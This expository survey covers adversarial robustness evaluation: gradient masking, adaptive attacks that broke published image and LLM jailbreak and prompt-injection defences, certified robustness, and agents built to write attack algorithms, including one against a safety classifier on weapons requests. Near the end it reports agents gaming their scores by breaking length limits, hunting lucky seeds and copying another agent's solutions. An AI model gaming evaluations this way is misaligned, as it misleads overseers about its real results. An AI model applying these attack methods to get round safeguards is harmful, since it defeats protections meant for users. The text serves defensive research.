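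Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, found that some failed attacks on an adversarially trained network had raised the loss as much as successful ones. They trace errors in robustness tests to three choices: which changes the tester allows, which loss the attack maximises, and how it searches. Gradient masking is an extreme failure of the search.

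### Testing the image defences again

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers had a way round each cause:

- If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker runs it normally to compute the output, but substitutes a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For a step that only cleans up the picture a little, it is often enough to pretend that the step does nothing.
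- If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- If a long chain of calculations makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables.

Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh, reducing accuracy to 55%. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and the version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the figure originally reported.

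Researchers responded by testing their defences more rigorously. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested by their developers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been through such tests, and got past every one. Because they chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, this result doesn't estimate how many published defences would fail. But they didn't choose them by whether the attacks succeeded, and all but one group of developers replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

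In one of these defences, each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. Changing the input by less than 0.1% can change which values are kept and make the loss jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Combined with adversarial training, this defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture at each of 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%, lower than it would have been with adversarial training alone.

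Another defence was a detector that added noise to a picture and checked how much the class scores changed. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture so that its scores, averaged over the noise, matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, and the detector caught none of them. A third defence was so random that it misclassified an unaltered picture 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until it was misclassified.

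Nearly all the researchers who proposed the defences had made an honest attempt at an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many had reused an attack designed to break an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

### Standard attacks and warning signs

One response was to set a standard minimum test. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of projected gradient descent, one attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one that uses no gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail. Suppose two attacks each break 300 of 1,000 pictures, and 200 of those pictures are the same. Either attack alone would suggest a robust accuracy of 70%, but together they show that it is at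 most 60%.

AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so researchers can't make their own defence look good by tuning the attacks badly, and scores from different papers are comparable. But its four attacks aren't adapted to the defence being tested. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench, the leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, therefore also lists the best known estimate of each model's robustness.

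Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient attack isn't working properly:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Random changes within the budget fool the model where the gradient attack fails.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.
- Some accuracy remains even with an unlimited budget, although the attacker could then replace the whole picture.

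The classifier with the rounded score shows the last two on the list, because the gradient attack does not change the input at any budget. The checks miss some cases of masking, but they take little compute.

Carlini and colleagues included such checks in their 2019 guide to evaluating defences. They also ask a defence's inventors to work out why existing attacks might fail against it and to change the attacks accordingly. Running well-known attacks with their default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those settings against older defences. Carlini and colleagues also see no reason to study an attacker who doesn't know that the defence exists, since resisting such an attacker is the bare minimum.

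### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers working on language models mostly did not follow this advice. They tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose search attacks run with little compute. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. For each, they kept the original benchmark where they could and chose the attack they expected to work best, whether it used gradients, reinforcement learning or a genetic search. They checked the successes by hand, because an attack can also fool a model that serves as judge.

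| Kind of defence | Number tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | over 95% for two, 98% for one |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96%, 100% and 100% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | 4 | over 90% for three, 71% for one |
| A check that relies on a secret | 2 | 95% for one, every trial for the other |

Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo, for example, 2% of static attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 96% of adaptive attacks. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

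Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence they faced. On a selected set of scenarios, the genetic search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in 100%. The comparison favours the participants, because only one of hundreds had to succeed in each scenario, but it still shows that the search missed attacks that exist.

The fixed test sets were misleading because they contained attacks that everyone already knew. A filter that only memorised 500 published attacks would stop all 500 and no new ones. Real defences are less crude, but their developers often trained or tuned them on attacks from the same small collections. In most of machine learning, a system overfitted in this way is still useful for ordinary inputs that resemble its training data, whereas an attacker has every reason to send inputs that don't.

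Another 2025 study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, reached the same result for eight agent defences. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each defence.

### How strong should the attacker be?

Defenders can object that few real attackers have unlimited computing power and a full description of the defence. A defence that raises the cost of an attack from $1 to $1,000 will deter many criminals, even if a well-funded laboratory can break it.

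Some recent papers state a narrower threat model for this reason. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites the user's prompt according to a rule. It distinguishes attackers who don't know about the defence, those who know that one exists, and those who know the exact rule. The experiments cover only attackers who don't know about the defence, and the paper claims no robustness against those who know the rule. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the defence except secret credentials, but has only black-box access. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that disagreements about a defence are often actually about the threat model.

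Nasr and colleagues answer that they were testing whether the defences work, not how expensive they are to break. They accept that a defence may rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption takes more computation than anyone can perform, while an attacker can pay for a few days on rented processors. They also grant that detectors have some practical value because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

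The answer is convincing where a defence's inventors claimed general robustness, as most had. Knowing how the defence worked also mattered less than the objection implies. Against one of the two defences that rely on a secret, 76% of attacks succeeded when the search had no information about how the defence worked, and 95% succeeded when it had that information.

But the objection is right that the effort an attack takes matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy a system, and testers can report it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) gives results for two budgets. The most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, and 66% at the maximum budget.

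### Proving that no attack exists

In certified robustness, the developer proves that no harmful change exists within the budget, rather than searching for one.

For the two-input classifier, if each input changes by at most ε, the score falls by at most 2ε + ε = 3ε. This proves that for the input with a score of 0.1, no change of up to 0.03 per input can alter the answer, with or without the rounding.

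Deep networks are harder to verify. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that exact verification of common networks is NP-complete, which rules it out for real-time use on networks of a useful size. Developers therefore calculate bounds on the network's outputs. In *interval bound propagation*, they start with the range of values each pixel may take and calculate the resulting range of every number in each layer, up to the class scores. If the lower bound on the right class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no allowed change to the pixels can change the answer.

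These ranges are often much too wide. Suppose two units in a network both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method treats the units as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. The method can therefore fail to certify a picture even when the model is robust on it.

Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight. The relation between the two kinds of robust training is

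loss under the attack found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss calculated from the bounds

Adversarial training minimises the left side and certified training minimises the right. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that the best current methods for common networks combine the two, because certified training alone lowers ordinary accuracy too much. Oddly, training with tighter bounds tends to produce worse networks, apparently because the loss becomes harder to minimise.

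Another approach is to build the network so that its scores can't change quickly. If the Euclidean distance between two sets of scores is never more than L times the distance between the inputs, the answer is safe within a distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L)

With L = 1 and scores of 3.2 and 2.5, the distance is about 0.49. The calculation needs only one run of the network.

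*Randomised smoothing* works with any classifier. The developer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under this noise, and p_B that of the next. The answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

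The formula is easiest to understand when the boundary between the two classes is flat. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the picture is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, which is a distance of 0.64. An attacker who moves the picture that far straight toward the boundary ties the vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that a flat boundary is the worst case, so no other classifier with the same votes can be fooled by a smaller change.

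The exact value of p_A is unknown, so the developer estimates it by sampling. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), each CIFAR-10 picture takes 10,100 runs of the network, and each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The paper uses a cautious lower estimate of p_A and the simpler formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals the full formula when p_B = 1 − p_A. With σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote across 10,000 runs gives a radius of about 0.80. A larger σ would raise this ceiling, but the classifier would have to recognise noisier pictures.

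Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate guarantees a stable answer, not a correct one, so a classifier can have a certificate for a wrong answer. The guarantee applies only to the distance used in the proof, so it does not cover a rotated picture or a border around a video.

### Between the proof and the attack

For a given model and budget, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy (the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate) and the accuracy under attack. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pictures, 400 are correctly classified and certified, and the model misclassifies another 450, either without an attack or under one. The true figure is then between 40% and 55%, with the remaining 150 pictures undecided. Better proofs raise the lower figure, and better attacks reduce the upper one.

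If accuracy under attack fell below certified accuracy, the certificate would be wrong. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses AutoAttack to check its certificates this way and finds no contradiction.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is large on CIFAR-10. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) gives 78.1% as the best certified accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 0.141. Spread evenly over a picture, that distance changes each color value by less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In Bunzel's comparison, 20 robust models averaged about the same accuracy, 76.4%, under attack at a distance of 0.5, which is more than three times as large. The two figures come from different models, so the gap reflects both loose proofs and the accuracy that certified models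 lose to make proofs possible. Better attacks may also narrow the gap by lowering accuracy under attack.

### Certificates against poisoning

A developer can also prove that a limited amount of poisoned data won't change an answer. One method divides the training data into groups, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group based on its content, so adding an example affects only one group and at most one vote.

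Suppose 50 models classify a picture, 35 as "stop sign" and 15 as "speed limit". Nine added examples can change at most nine votes, which leaves a majority of 26 to 24. Ten could produce a tie, so the certificate for this picture covers nine poisoned examples, whatever they contain.

However, each model sees only a fiftieth of the data. For large language models, this loss of data is probably too great. To guarantee an answer against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a developer would need a lead of more than 500 votes. That would take at least 501 models that all agree, each trained on less than 0.2% of the data.

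Differential privacy also gives a certificate, but at ε = 1 its bound already guaranteed nothing with five poisoned film reviews. Neither method can certify a model that someone else has already trained.

### Setting AI systems to attack defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because every defence needed its own analysis. Researchers have since assigned that analysis to AI agents.

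Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 working implementations of published image defences for *AutoAdvExBench*, plus 24 published defences that a Google self-study course had rewritten as clear exercises. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if it brought accuracy below half its normal level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real implementations (about 21%) and 13 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises (75%), but at most nine of the real implementations.

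Carlini, Rando and colleagues also recorded where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the real code:

| Step | Implementations completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step attack that succeeds | 11 |

Most failures came from messy code. No model broke any of the 16 defences for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks. The last failures came from masked gradients, which the agent never repaired. An AI attacker of that generation could therefore have made the same mistake as the human inventors. Today's agents are much better programmers and would very probably do better, but the clean exercises overstated what agents could do with real code.

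*Claudini* (2026) uses agents differently, to write new attack algorithms instead of individual attacks. The algorithms search for a short text that makes a model with known parameters produce a chosen sequence of tokens. An agent starts with more than 30 published algorithms and their results. It proposes a new one, tests it with a fixed amount of computation, looks at the score and tries again, about 100 times.

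Claude Opus 4.6 used a single request to develop algorithms for attacking GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that judges whether messages are safe. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the best algorithm succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best published one. A second, independent run reached 75%, so the improvement was not due to luck.

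Agents also developed attack algorithms on other models, where the goal was to make the model produce random tokens. The best of these algorithms succeeded in all 50 prompt-injection tests against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, while the best published algorithm, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. The agents had never seen that model or that task.

The agents mostly recombined and tuned published ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 when it started with the whole collection of published algorithms, but only 2.12 when it started with one, even with internet access. The attacks also need the target model's gradients, so they don't work directly against closed models.

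Several agents tried to raise their scores without finding a better algorithm. In one run, Claude lengthened the attack text beyond the limit and searched for lucky random seeds. This greatly improved results on the request it was practising on but not on new ones. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that worked only because the target was shorter than the attack text. In a different run, it looked at another agent's solutions on the same machines and tried to build on them. Researchers who use agents as attackers therefore need test cases that the agents can't see, and people to review what the agents did.

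AI attackers can also show which defences work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that tried to make models reveal secrets, adapting to nine defensive set-ups over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only set-up that withstood the attacks used ordinary code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This approach suits cases where the developer can specify exactly what must not get out, such as a password, but harmful advice is much harder to specify.

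*Claudini* argues that surviving attacks of this kind should be the minimum requirement for any claim of robustness. That seems reasonable, because an agent can test every new defence harder than most inventors have tested their own. The requirement would also catch more false claims before publication. However, a pass could still mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. In Google's tests with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, a ready-made attack broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and giving it more turns did not seem to help. An adaptive attacker broke 6 with no more than 25 queries. Four extra scenarios are weak evidence of how much better the adaptive attacker is, but they show that the ready-made attack missed some failures.
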